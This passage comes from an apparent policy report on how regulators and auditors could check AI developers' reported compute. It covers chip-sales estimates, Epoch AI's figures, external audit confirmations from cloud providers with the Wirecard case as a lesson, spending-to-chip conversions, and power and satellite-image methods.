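Epoch then compares the results with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed the same through 2025, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending even though Meta was expanding in AI. Epoch thought this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from about 11% to 13%. The change seems reasonable, but a checker should make such judgments before seeing Meta's report.

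A share of revenue also understates the number of chips that a large buyer gets, since large buyers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, they receive more chips per dollar than the average customer by a factor of

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, the correction is 3–6%.

Ownership estimates are much tighter when the owner publishes counts. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips, disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, and it reported its power capacity every quarter after that. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025, with a 90% probability that the true number was between 758,000 and 805,000. As a check, Epoch calculated that such a fleet should have earned $4.93 billion in rent in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

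### Chips that aren't running yet, or any more

Chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. If that customer is a server maker, the chips still have to be built into servers, shipped to a data center and installed. CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it was down to weeks. Epoch assumes a total lag of half a quarter to two quarters.

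Even a short delay between a chip's sale and its use matters because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them would have been running by then if the lag was one quarter, but only about 12 million if it was two.

Using one typical lag for all chips can also mislead. Suppose two thirds of chips wait a year before being installed and the rest start running immediately, while total sales to date triple over the year from about 33 million to 100 million. A checker who applies a one-year lag to every chip would expect about 33 million to be running at the end of the year. The true figure would be a third of 100 million plus two thirds of 33 million, or about 56 million.

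If a developer reports fewer chips than it bought because some haven't been installed yet, those chips should appear in its report one or two quarters later. The checker has to follow each batch, because newer purchases may be waiting for installation by then. Delays can be longer when a new product has problems, as in early 2025, when overheating held up many racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems. But if the same batch is still missing after a year, the developer needs a better explanation than slow installation.

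The gap from retired chips follows the opposite pattern, widening as the fleet ages and consisting of the oldest models. Epoch doesn't subtract retired chips, although it thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years. This omission matters little for now, because if the stock triples every year, chips more than three years old make up less than 4% of it. They would matter much more if growth slowed.

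### How the error grows: Google at the end of 2025

Google DeepMind is a good test because it requires every step. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts with 3.73 million H100e of TPUs and 1.23 million of Nvidia chips, then narrows the total down:

| Step | Share kept (90% interval) | Millions of H100e left (90% interval) | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google owns | – | 4.98 (4.25–5.85) | 1.4 |
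| Running | 69% (55–88%) | 3.42 (2.62–4.55) | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind uses | 46% (32–67%) | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 2.5 |

The running share comes from applying the lag to Google's estimated purchases. It is less certain than it looks, because in May Epoch put Google's running fleet at around 4 million H100e, assuming a one-quarter lag, compared with 3.42 million in the September model.

DeepMind's share is even harder to estimate. Google's parent, Alphabet, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but not whether it measured this in chips, power or dollars. The cloud half includes some DeepMind work, because it runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch estimates DeepMind's share at 35% of the cloud half (20–61%) and 57% of the internal half (40–81%), which averages to 46%. It supports these estimates with indirect evidence,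 such as Alphabet's spending on shared AI research, but admits to "significant guesswork".

Multiplying the low ends of all three intervals would give 0.75 million H100e, and multiplying the high ends would give 3.45 million. Epoch's final range is narrower because the three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Its model repeatedly draws a random value for each input, and the final range covers the middle 90% of the results.

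A checker can get nearly the same answer by hand. Each interval in the chain amounts to an error factor, so that the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by that factor and the estimate multiplied by it. The factors are about 1.17 for ownership, 1.26 for the running share and 1.45 for DeepMind's share. If the errors are independent, they combine into an overall factor *F*:

$$\ln F = \sqrt{(\ln 1.17)^2 + (\ln 1.26)^2 + (\ln 1.45)^2} \approx 0.46$$

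This makes *F* about 1.59 and the range about 1.0 to 2.5 million.

The checker can also use the formula to see which information is worth getting. Knowing Google's purchases exactly would only lower *F* from 1.59 to 1.55. Also knowing exactly how many of its chips were running would lower it to 1.45. Knowing DeepMind's exact share, without learning anything more about purchases or installation, would lower it to 1.32. Most of the error comes from uncertainty about Google's internal allocation, which sellers' records don't contain.

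### Invoices, serial numbers and physical counts

An auditor with access can replace the estimates of ownership and installation with records. To look for unreported chips, the auditor gets a list of deliveries, ideally directly from the supplier, and checks that each serial number appears in the developer's equipment register. To confirm that reported chips exist, the auditor starts with the register and locates the listed chips in the data center.

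The auditor doesn't need to trace every chip. If a share *p* of delivered chips is missing from the register, a random sample of *n* will include at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 5% of the chips are missing, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of catching at least one. After finding one, the auditor would need a larger sample to estimate how many more are missing. The sample also has to come from the full list of deliveries. If the auditor picks a few buildings and checks every chip inside, a developer that left out one building could easily pass.

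Invoices prove that somebody bought the chips, but not where the chips are now. Epoch mentions an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia, and that the rest may have gone to China. Finding such a gap requires comparing orders with a physical count. Comparing serial numbers also exposes double counting, such as when a cloud company and its tenant both report the same machines as their own.

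Developers that rent their chips will have few purchase invoices to show. Their auditor has to ask the cloud provider for either written confirmation of the number of chips or permission to count them.

### Rented, resold and smuggled chips

Rented chips can change users without a sale. In May 2026 SpaceX, which owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. The deal gave Anthropic the use of about 280,000 H100 equivalents, but the ownership data stayed the same. Location data wouldn't have shown the change either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a system's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, since many systems are available remotely.

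Nvidia says in its annual filing that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting computing capacity from Nvidia's customers. Epoch takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words, but the filing gives no amount.

Once a company's in-house chips are sold directly to others, a checker can no longer credit all of them to that company. Through 2025, Epoch could credit every TPU to Google. Anthropic then ordered $21 billion worth of them from Broadcom, which aimed to deliver one gigawatt of capacity in 2026. Epoch converts this to roughly 600,000 chips, which would be about 1.4 million H100e. If those deliveries go as planned, a checker who still credited every TPU to Google would overstate Google's compute by nearly as much as Epoch's entire estimate for DeepMind in 2025. One warning sign would be Google reporting less compute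 than the checker expected and Anthropic reporting more.

Smuggled chips appear in Nvidia's sales under the wrong owner. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, in breach of US export controls. Its median estimate for official Nvidia sales to Chinese customers since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. An estimate of a Chinese developer's Nvidia chips based on official sales could therefore miss most of them. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which US rules allowed as of early 2026, so even a complete count of chips inside China would miss some of the compute they use.

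Smuggling is a smaller problem for the large American developers. Even the high estimate of smuggled chips is about 8% of worldwide sales to date, and most of those chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. Epoch assumes that none came from the purchases that Nvidia attributes to its largest customers.

### Finding missing chips and finding out what chips do

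Purchase records are most useful for checking whether a developer has left any chips out of its report. Every chip purchase involves a seller, and usually a server maker, a shipper and a bank. To hide a cluster, the developer would need all of them to keep quiet or falsify their records.

Using a chip for a different purpose leaves no such trail. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train its most advanced models there. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000. Purchase records can confirm that Meta bought the chips, but not how it used the rest. Meta might have used them to run experiments or to choose which posts and advertisements to show on Instagram, which also takes a large share of its chips.

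Without access, a checker can find only large omissions. The hidden cluster in the earlier example made up about 6% of the developer's compute. If ownership estimates for that developer were as uncertain as Epoch's for Google (±15–17%), the cluster would be too small to detect from them. An auditor could find it in an afternoon by checking the supplier's delivery list.

A regulator that receives reports from every developer can also check that their combined total doesn't exceed the number of chips that exist. At present this limit is too loose to catch much exaggeration. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the central estimates for the five leading developers at the end of 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e, compared with about 16 million running worldwide. All five could have doubled their figures without exceeding the worldwide total.

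Comparing developers with each other is more promising. Epoch AI explains that some of the uncertainty in its ownership estimates is shared, because an error in the total number of Nvidia chips affects the estimate for every company that owns them. If all the reports are 10% above the checker's estimates, the most likely cause is an error in the price the checker assumed for an Nvidia chip. If only one report is 10% high and the others match, it deserves more attention, even though the difference is well within the error of each individual estimate.

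## Confirmations from cloud providers and other suppliers

The cloud companies that rent chips to AI developers charge by the hour, so they keep careful records of how many chips each customer rented, of what type and for how long. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their capacity, these records cover most of what a compute report should contain.

An auditor can get information from those records through an external confirmation, in which a third party writes directly to the auditor about a figure. Auditors mostly use confirmations for bank balances and unpaid customer bills. Audits of US-listed companies follow PCAOB's *AS 2310*. Many other countries use the international standard, ISA 505, which XRB's *ISA (NZ) 505 External Confirmations* (2011) reproduces for New Zealand. An answer by phone doesn't count as a confirmation under either standard.

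### From the request to the reply

The auditor starts by choosing whom to ask. Under AS 2310, the auditor must choose someone who knows the information and consider any reason that person might have to give a misleading answer. At a cloud provider, the billing department or the team that runs the data centers would be a better choice than the account manager, who may earn a commission on the developer's contract.

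The request can either state the developer's figure and ask whether the provider agrees, or leave a blank for the provider to fill in. A blank form may give better evidence, because a busy clerk can sign a stated figure without looking anything up. But fewer people return blank forms, because they take more work. That is a problem for an auditor writing to 5,000 customers, but a checker writing to five cloud providers can follow up with each one.

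A negative confirmation asks the recipient to reply only if they disagree. Silence could mean that the figure is right or that nobody read the request. AS 2310 doesn't let auditors rely on negative confirmations alone, and the FRC prohibits them in British audits.

The auditor also has to select the items, send the request and receive the reply without going through the company. Otherwise the company could change a number on the way or write the reply itself. Warning signs include a reply that comes from a different address, lacks a signature or has no trace of the original request. ISA 505 calls for testing at least some addresses before sending any requests, and suggests phoning the supposed sender of an emailed reply. The phone number should come from somewhere other than the email.

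If no reply comes, the auditor follows up and then looks for other evidence, such as contracts and payments. For cash, under AS 2310, the auditor can view the account directly on the bank's secure website. A checker could similarly log in to the cloud provider's billing system. But under ISA 505, sometimes no substitute is good enough, such as when the information exists only outside the company or when managers may be colluding with others. In those cases, a missing reply affects the auditor's opinion.

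Auditors call a reply that differs from the company's figure an exception. Suppose a developer reports 100,000 H100s at one provider on June 30 and the provider answers 112,000. The provider's logs show that 7,000 of the extra chips were still going through acceptance tests, and the reporting rules exclude chips until they pass. The other 5,000 are on the account of a subsidiary that the developer forgot to include, so the report understates the total by 5,000 chips. The auditor should generally use outside evidence to resolve exceptions, and should also check whether the same weakness, here a poor list of subsidiaries, has caused errors elsewhere.

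### Documents that reach the auditor through the developer

A developer may offer to forward its cloud bills. These come from an outside source, but the developer could have edited them first. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, has a new paragraph, .10A, on electronic documents of this kind. It applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025.

Paragraph .10A requires the auditor to find out where the document came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified the information or test the company's controls over it. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) relaxes the testing requirement. The board won't penalize an auditor for skipping the test if there is no more than "a remote possibility" that changes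 have made the information unreliable.

PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025) describes a case in which an auditor can skip testing PDF invoices because they come from many unrelated vendors, each of which accounts for a tiny part of the company's costs. But a checker should always test cloud bills, because a handful of them can cover most of a developer's compute and some of the vendors own shares in the developer.

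In the other example, a bank sends payment data to a company automatically, and the company's software converts the data into its own format. The auditor has to test the converted data and can do so by comparing a selection of payments with bank statements. A developer's compute dashboard may work similarly, taking usage data from several providers and converting it into H100 equivalents. A checker can compare the usage data for some sites and months with the providers' own statements and then redo the conversion.

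### How false confirmations got past Wirecard's auditor

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist. The money was supposedly in Asian escrow accounts that a trustee held for Wirecard. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had asked for confirmations.

In early 2016 EY asked Citadelle, a trustee in Singapore, how much it held for Wirecard at the end of 2015. According to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), Citadelle's director answered truthfully that it held nothing, although Wirecard's accounts showed about €150 million there. When EY asked for clarification, Wirecard's head of accounting replied that the answer covered only "direct cash" and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle confirmed the full amount the same day.

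Citadelle's director had used wording supplied by Wirecard's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, according to court documents described in The Star's *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard* (2026). Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard executive, testified in Munich that in later years he himself forged bank statements and confirmations, which Citadelle then sent to EY. Altogether, Citadelle issued 13 false letters for more than €1.1 billion, according to Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* (2026) reported that the Munich trial was nearing its end in November 2026.

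EY had the right answer but abandoned it after asking the company under audit to explain the difference. If a cloud provider reports more chips than the developer does, the checker should ask the provider again, preferably speaking to someone else there, and request to see the usage records.

EY also relied on the trustee when the money was supposedly at a bank, OCBC. Between 2016 and 2018 it did not check the balances directly with OCBC, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. EY has said Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on the trustee. A developer that rents through a reseller creates a similar problem, so the checker should get an answer from the company that operates the machines.

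Some confirming parties are careless rather than dishonest. Singapore Police Force's *Director convicted and jailed four weeks for failing to use reasonable diligence* (2024) describes another Singapore director, who signed seven letters about balances at a different company without checking its bank account. A blank form would at least have required someone to fill in the balance, but Wirecard's managers would probably have provided the figure.

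The Italian food company Parmalat, which collapsed in 2003, used a simpler trick when it told its auditor to send a confirmation request to an address that belonged to one of Parmalat's own lawyers, according to Fortune (2020). An auditor who looked up the address independently would have had a good chance of noticing the trick.

### What to ask a cloud provider

A request for a single total would give the checker little to investigate if it differed from the developer's report. A more useful request would ask for:

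| Information | What the checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours by chip type, site and month | Convert every chip to H100e in the same way, and compare each site with its electricity use |
| Capacity reserved and capacity used | Find out which of the two the developer reported |
| Amounts billed, including credits and discounts | Compare the bill with the developer's payments and the provider's revenue |
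| All accounts linked to the developer, including subsidiaries and resellers | Look for capacity missing from the report |
| Chips running the developer's models for the provider's own customers | Count this capacity once, under a stated rule |
| Investments, revenue sharing and side agreements | Judge how independent the provider is |

Reserved and used capacity can differ a lot. If a developer reserves 10,000 chips for a 30-day month, it has 7.2 million chip-hours available. If it runs jobs for 5.4 million of them, it could report either 10,000 chips or an average of 7,500, and have records to support either figure. Neither figure shows how much of the chips' computing power the jobs used, because a chip running a job at 30% of its peak speed still counts as fully used on a bill.

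Chips that run a developer's models for the cloud provider's own customers need a separate line because developers account for them differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to developers' models through their cloud services. Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales and counts all the revenue as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used for such sales and booked only 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting in its compute estimates, and thinks this choice could change them by around 10–25%.

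Requests should also go to providers the developer hasn't named, in case it left a contract out of its report. Large cloud companies are few enough that a regulator could write to all of them and require those that supplied nothing to say so.

Even an honest and careful provider can't confirm everything a developer reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined what providers could learn without reading their customers' code or data. Providers have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. These are probably enough to measure how much compute a job used and to recognize certain kinds of work, such as training a very large model, but not to determine what data the developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

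A provider might confirm that a developer trained something on 20,000 chips throughout May, but not whether the training was meant to make a model safer or more capable. It could even mistake reinforcement learning for inference. Checking the share of compute that a developer reports using for safety still requires access to the developer's own records.

### Converting spending into chips

People without the power to send confirmations often know only what a developer spent, from a news report or a financial filing. They can convert the money into chips:

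$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{spending per year}}{\text{price per H100e-hour} \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours}}$$

Epoch AI used this method to estimate Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024. The news site The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Putting the 2024 total into the formula would give the average for the year, which is too low for December because spending was growing so fast. If spending grew at a steady exponential rate, by a factor of about 2.7 a year, the rate at the end of 2024 would have been

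$$\$2.5 \text{ billion} \times \frac{\ln 2.7}{1 - 1/2.7} \approx \$3.9 \text{ billion a year}$$

Epoch thinks that more of the growth probably came late in 2025, which lowers its central estimate to $3.58 billion.

For the price, it uses $1.95 per H100e-hour. One-year H100 rentals had fallen from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, since it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips from Google and Amazon, but its bill may also have included extras beyond chip time. The calculation is then

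$$\frac{\$3.58 \text{ billion}}{\$1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 209{,}600$$

The full model gives a median of 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

The spending rate and the price contribute about equally to the error. Their 90% intervals correspond to error factors of roughly 1.28 and 1.29, which combine to 1.43 if the errors are independent. A confirmed bill for December 2024 would remove only the error from the spending rate, while a confirmed number of chip-hours would remove both errors, so the request should cover chip-hours as well as dollars.

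Old prices can cause much larger errors. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. Epoch presumes these are Blackwell chips, equal to around 280,000 H100e, which would make the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour. A checker who used the 2024 price of $1.95 would conclude that Google was renting about 646,000 H100e, more than twice the likely number.

Prices differ between developers as well. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but an OpenAI memo estimated that Anthropic ended the year with about three quarters of OpenAI's data center capacity. Cheaper chips, growth late in the year or different accounting could explain part of the gap, and OpenAI may have misjudged its competitor's capacity. Applying OpenAI's average price to Anthropic's spending could have seriously underestimated Anthropic's capacity.

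### How CoreWeave's accounts limit Meta's rented capacity

A supplier's public accounts can give an upper limit on what a customer bought, even if they never name the customer. Meta signed a contract with CoreWeave in 2025 worth up to $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. CoreWeave's chief executive said the capacity would come online in 2026 but did not say how quickly.

CoreWeave earned about $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Its two largest customers provided 45% and 20% of it, and no other customer provided more than 10%. Epoch AI is almost certain that the largest two were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta paid CoreWeave at most $200 million that quarter, which is $800 million a year, or about a third of the contract's full rate.

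To get an upper limit, the checker should convert the $200 million into compute at the lowest plausible price. Epoch estimates that Meta pays between $1.20 and $1.50 per H100e-hour, and $1.20 gives a maximum of about 76,000 H100e. But this is an average for the quarter. If CoreWeave had switched on all of Meta's chips at the start of March, $200 million could have paid for about 228,000 H100e, which is roughly the capacity the whole contract would cover at that price. The accounts therefore show that Meta didn't have that much capacity all quarter, but it could have had it by the last day.

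The ceiling covers only Meta's spending at CoreWeave, and Meta also had contracts with Google, Oracle and Nebius. The ceiling also depends on who CoreWeave's two largest customers were. If Meta had been the 20% customer, its spending would have been at least twice the ceiling. Microsoft was probably the largest customer, because that customer provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and Microsoft has historically been its dominant customer.

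A checker has to recalculate the limit every quarter, because it depends on the provider's revenue. CoreWeave (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $2.6 billion, so a customer accounting for just under 10% of that could have been spending at a rate of about $1 billion a year.

### Suppliers with a stake in the answer

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Nvidia invest in AI developers that they supply. Some suppliers also share revenue with developers, and Anthropic's cloud partners reportedly received $360 million in 2025 from sales of its models. If a law capped a developer's compute, its suppliers would lose business, so they might want to help it underreport its use. A smaller provider can depend just as much on a developer without owning shares in it. In September 2025, CoreWeave's backlog of contracted revenue was $55.6 billion, and OpenAI's commitments to it totaled up to $22.4 billion,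 according to Business Wire (2025).

A statement from Google about how much capacity it allocates to DeepMind would be internal evidence, even in a formal letter. So would statements from Meta and SpaceX about their own data centers. Confirmation is therefore most useful for OpenAI and Anthropic. It can't establish DeepMind's share of Google's chips, which is the largest uncertainty in the estimate from chip sales.

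One reply to the worry about independence is that suppliers have their own audited accounts. A provider that concealed a cluster of 62,500 H100e, rented at $1.95 an hour each, would have to record about $1.07 billion a year as coming from another customer. That would be 13% of CoreWeave's annualized revenue in early 2026, and its auditor would probably ask who the customer was. Amazon and Microsoft have annual revenues of hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could hide that amount much more easily.

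Asking several suppliers also helps, because a false answer from one cloud provider can conceal only the chips at that provider. The checker can compare the answer with records from the companies that sold the provider servers or electricity. Some suppliers also compete with the developer. Google and SpaceX, for example, both rent chips to Anthropic. Neither obviously wants to help Anthropic evade a limit, although both would like to keep the rental income.

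Legal penalties make collusion riskier for the person who signs. A Singapore court sentenced Citadelle's director to 10 years in prison and an associate who instigated five of the letters to six and a half years. Both men are appealing, according to the Singapore Police Force. The sentences came almost ten years after the first false letter, too late to protect Wirecard's investors, but the threat of prison might still deter a named employee at a cloud provider from signing a false confirmation. A compute law could require a named employee to sign, and could punish careless answers as well as deliberate lies.

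These safeguards should make confirmations fairly reliable against honest mistakes and deception by a developer acting alone. They are much weaker if a large provider helps the developer deceive. A checker who suspects this should give more weight to evidence from companies with no stake in the developer.

### Who could make a provider answer

Auditors usually can't force a third party to reply. Cloud contracts tend to be confidential, and ISA 505 notes that some confirming parties will answer only with the client's authorization. If the client refuses to let the auditor send a request, the auditor must ask why, look for evidence that the reason is valid and try other tests. An unreasonable refusal may be a sign of fraud, and the auditor must report it to the company's board or equivalent and consider its effect on the audit opinion. Academics and journalists have less leverage over a company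 that refuses.

Governments can compel answers if the law gives them the power. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission used such a power to order Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their investments and partnerships. That inquiry concerned competition, and a regular check of compute reports would need its own legal basis.

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues proposed extending these requirements to domestic customers and having providers check what developers told the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department issued final rules for cloud providers.

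A new law could require developers to authorize their suppliers to answer the regulator's questions when they file a compute report. It would also have to require the suppliers to answer, since permission alone doesn't guarantee a reply. Foreign providers would be harder to compel. Heim and colleagues warned that without cooperation between countries, AI development could move to places with less oversight, where a regulator's request might get no answer.

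## Electricity use and data center capacity

If a cloud provider doesn't answer a checker's questions, the checker can still examine the provider's electricity use. AI chips draw a lot of power and turn nearly all of it into heat, so a large site needs substations and rows of cooling units, which are hard to conceal. The power company also keeps its own records.

Checkers can use electricity data in two ways. A site's power capacity, in megawatts, limits how many chips it can run, so checkers can test whether it could power the chips a developer reports. Its metered energy use, in megawatt-hours, depends on how hard the chips worked, so checkers might use it to estimate the number of operations. The first method already gives useful results, but the second has worked only on a very small scale.

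### From power to chips

A data center has to power the rest of each server as well as the chips, and then the cooling and other building systems. Epoch AI's *Estimation* combines these in one formula:

$$\text{total power} = \text{chip power} \times \text{chips} \times \text{server overhead} \times \text{PUE}$$

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia rates a server with eight of them at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, so the server overhead is a factor of 1.82. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power divided by the power its computing equipment draws (IT power). Specialized AI data centers in the United States had an average PUE of 1.14 in 2023. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts, so a site with that many would need 70 megawatts × 1.82 × 1.14, or about 145 megawatts.

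In its newer work on individual sites, described in *Methodology*, Epoch AI adds a factor for IT equipment outside the AI servers. This factor also happens to be 1.14, so a checker who left it out would overestimate the number of chips by 14%. For a site's capacity, Epoch assumes a PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. These values are higher than the average over a year because the site must have enough power to cool itself on the hottest days. Google's average was 1.09 in 2025.

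The type of chip makes a bigger difference:

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 754 |
| Nvidia B200 in a GB200 server | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |

A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could hold about 69,000 H100e if it used the oldest chips in the table, or 121,000 if it used the newest. Ambiguous product names can change the estimate by another factor of two, because one GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips. Epoch finds that people who mention 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 B200s, but a checker should ask which they mean.

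The formula also assumes that the operator reserves enough power for every server to run at its maximum. Servers rarely all peak together, so an operator can install more of them and briefly slow some down when necessary. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Patel and colleagues that found room for about 30% more servers in inference clusters. Training leaves much less room because thousands of chips peak at the same time. A checker who ignored this practice could wrongly accuse a developer of overstating how many chips it has.

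### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The inputs are:

| Input | Central value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Rounding in the disclosure | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
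| Correction in case the figure is total power | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own figure | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| **IT power after these corrections** | **1,950 MW** | **1,441 to 2,291 MW** |
| Delay between a chip's sale and its use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| IT equipment outside the servers | × 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |

To convert megawatts into chips, Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales, allowing for the delay. By the end of 2025, this gives about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell. That combination needs about 4,240 watts and provides 4.01 H100e, or 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.84 million H100e. Epoch's median is a little lower, partly because the fleet it estimates still includes some A100s, an older and less efficient chip.

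The delay matters because Nvidia was switching to Blackwell chips at the time, so a longer delay means fewer of them in the fleet. Uncertainty about the delay can change the estimated compute per megawatt by a factor of 0.83 to 1.16, while rounding has little effect.

The largest possible error comes from the meaning of "1.9 gigawatts". Epoch gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant total power, which a checker would have to divide by a PUE of between 1.1 and 1.7 to get IT power. Epoch favors IT power because technology companies quote it more often, and because total power would imply a surprisingly low count of just over a million H100e. A checker should not use the second reason, because that would mean choosing an input based on the result it gives. It would be better to ask OpenAI which it meant.

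Epoch also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud spending, using the method described earlier for Anthropic. The results agree closely for the end of 2025 but not for the end of 2024:

| | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

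The spending estimate for 2024 is 32% higher than the power estimate, though the intervals overlap. Epoch prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity on the dates in question, whereas the spending covers whole years. That is reasonable for estimating OpenAI's compute, but an independent check of OpenAI's reports needs power figures from another source. If OpenAI reported 1.74 million H100e to a regulator, agreement with the power estimate would show only that two of OpenAI's own statements are consistent.

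Epoch's estimate for Anthropic uses the power figure in OpenAI's memo, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, but the assumed mix has a limited effect on the estimate. Raising the share of Trainium2 from 20% to 80% lowers it by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100e. Evidence from individual sites gives a lower limit. Epoch estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e by the same date. If Anthropic had reported a total of 400,000, that campus alone would have been reason to question it.

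### Estimating a site's capacity from images and permits

Cooling equipment is usually the best visible clue to a site's power. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that most sites need large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, and satellite images can show how many there are and count their fans. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate capacity from the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and its floor area. It then calculates

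$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead is there because some of the heat comes from power supplies and lighting rather than from computing.

Epoch counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

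Omaha is one of two sites where Epoch could compare its estimate with the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost exactly right at both. At other sites it had only a reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, and its estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values. Epoch thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. If the errors follow a lognormal distribution, 90% of the estimates would be within a factor of about 1.54.

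These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted its cooling model after comparing it with the reference data. Estimates based on product specifications alone could be off by up to a factor of two. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model can't be used on them.

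Using more sources can improve a power estimate. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch found six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Adding up several sites also reduces the percentage error, as long as the sites' errors are independent. With ten sites of equal size, each accurate to within a factor of 1.54, the total would be accurate to about ±14%. But if the cooling model is 10% too high at every site, adding more sites won't reveal the error.

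Permits can show what a company plans to build before construction is visible in images. US data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough backup to cover the site's peak load, so the generators' total output is a rough guide to the site's capacity, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup than their peak load. Plans also change after the permit, so a checker needs a recent image to see what the company built.

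Satellite images can also reveal sites that a developer left out of its report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent source because public lists of data centers vary in completeness and accuracy. Even Epoch's list covered only about 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The list focuses on large sites, but many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of compute.

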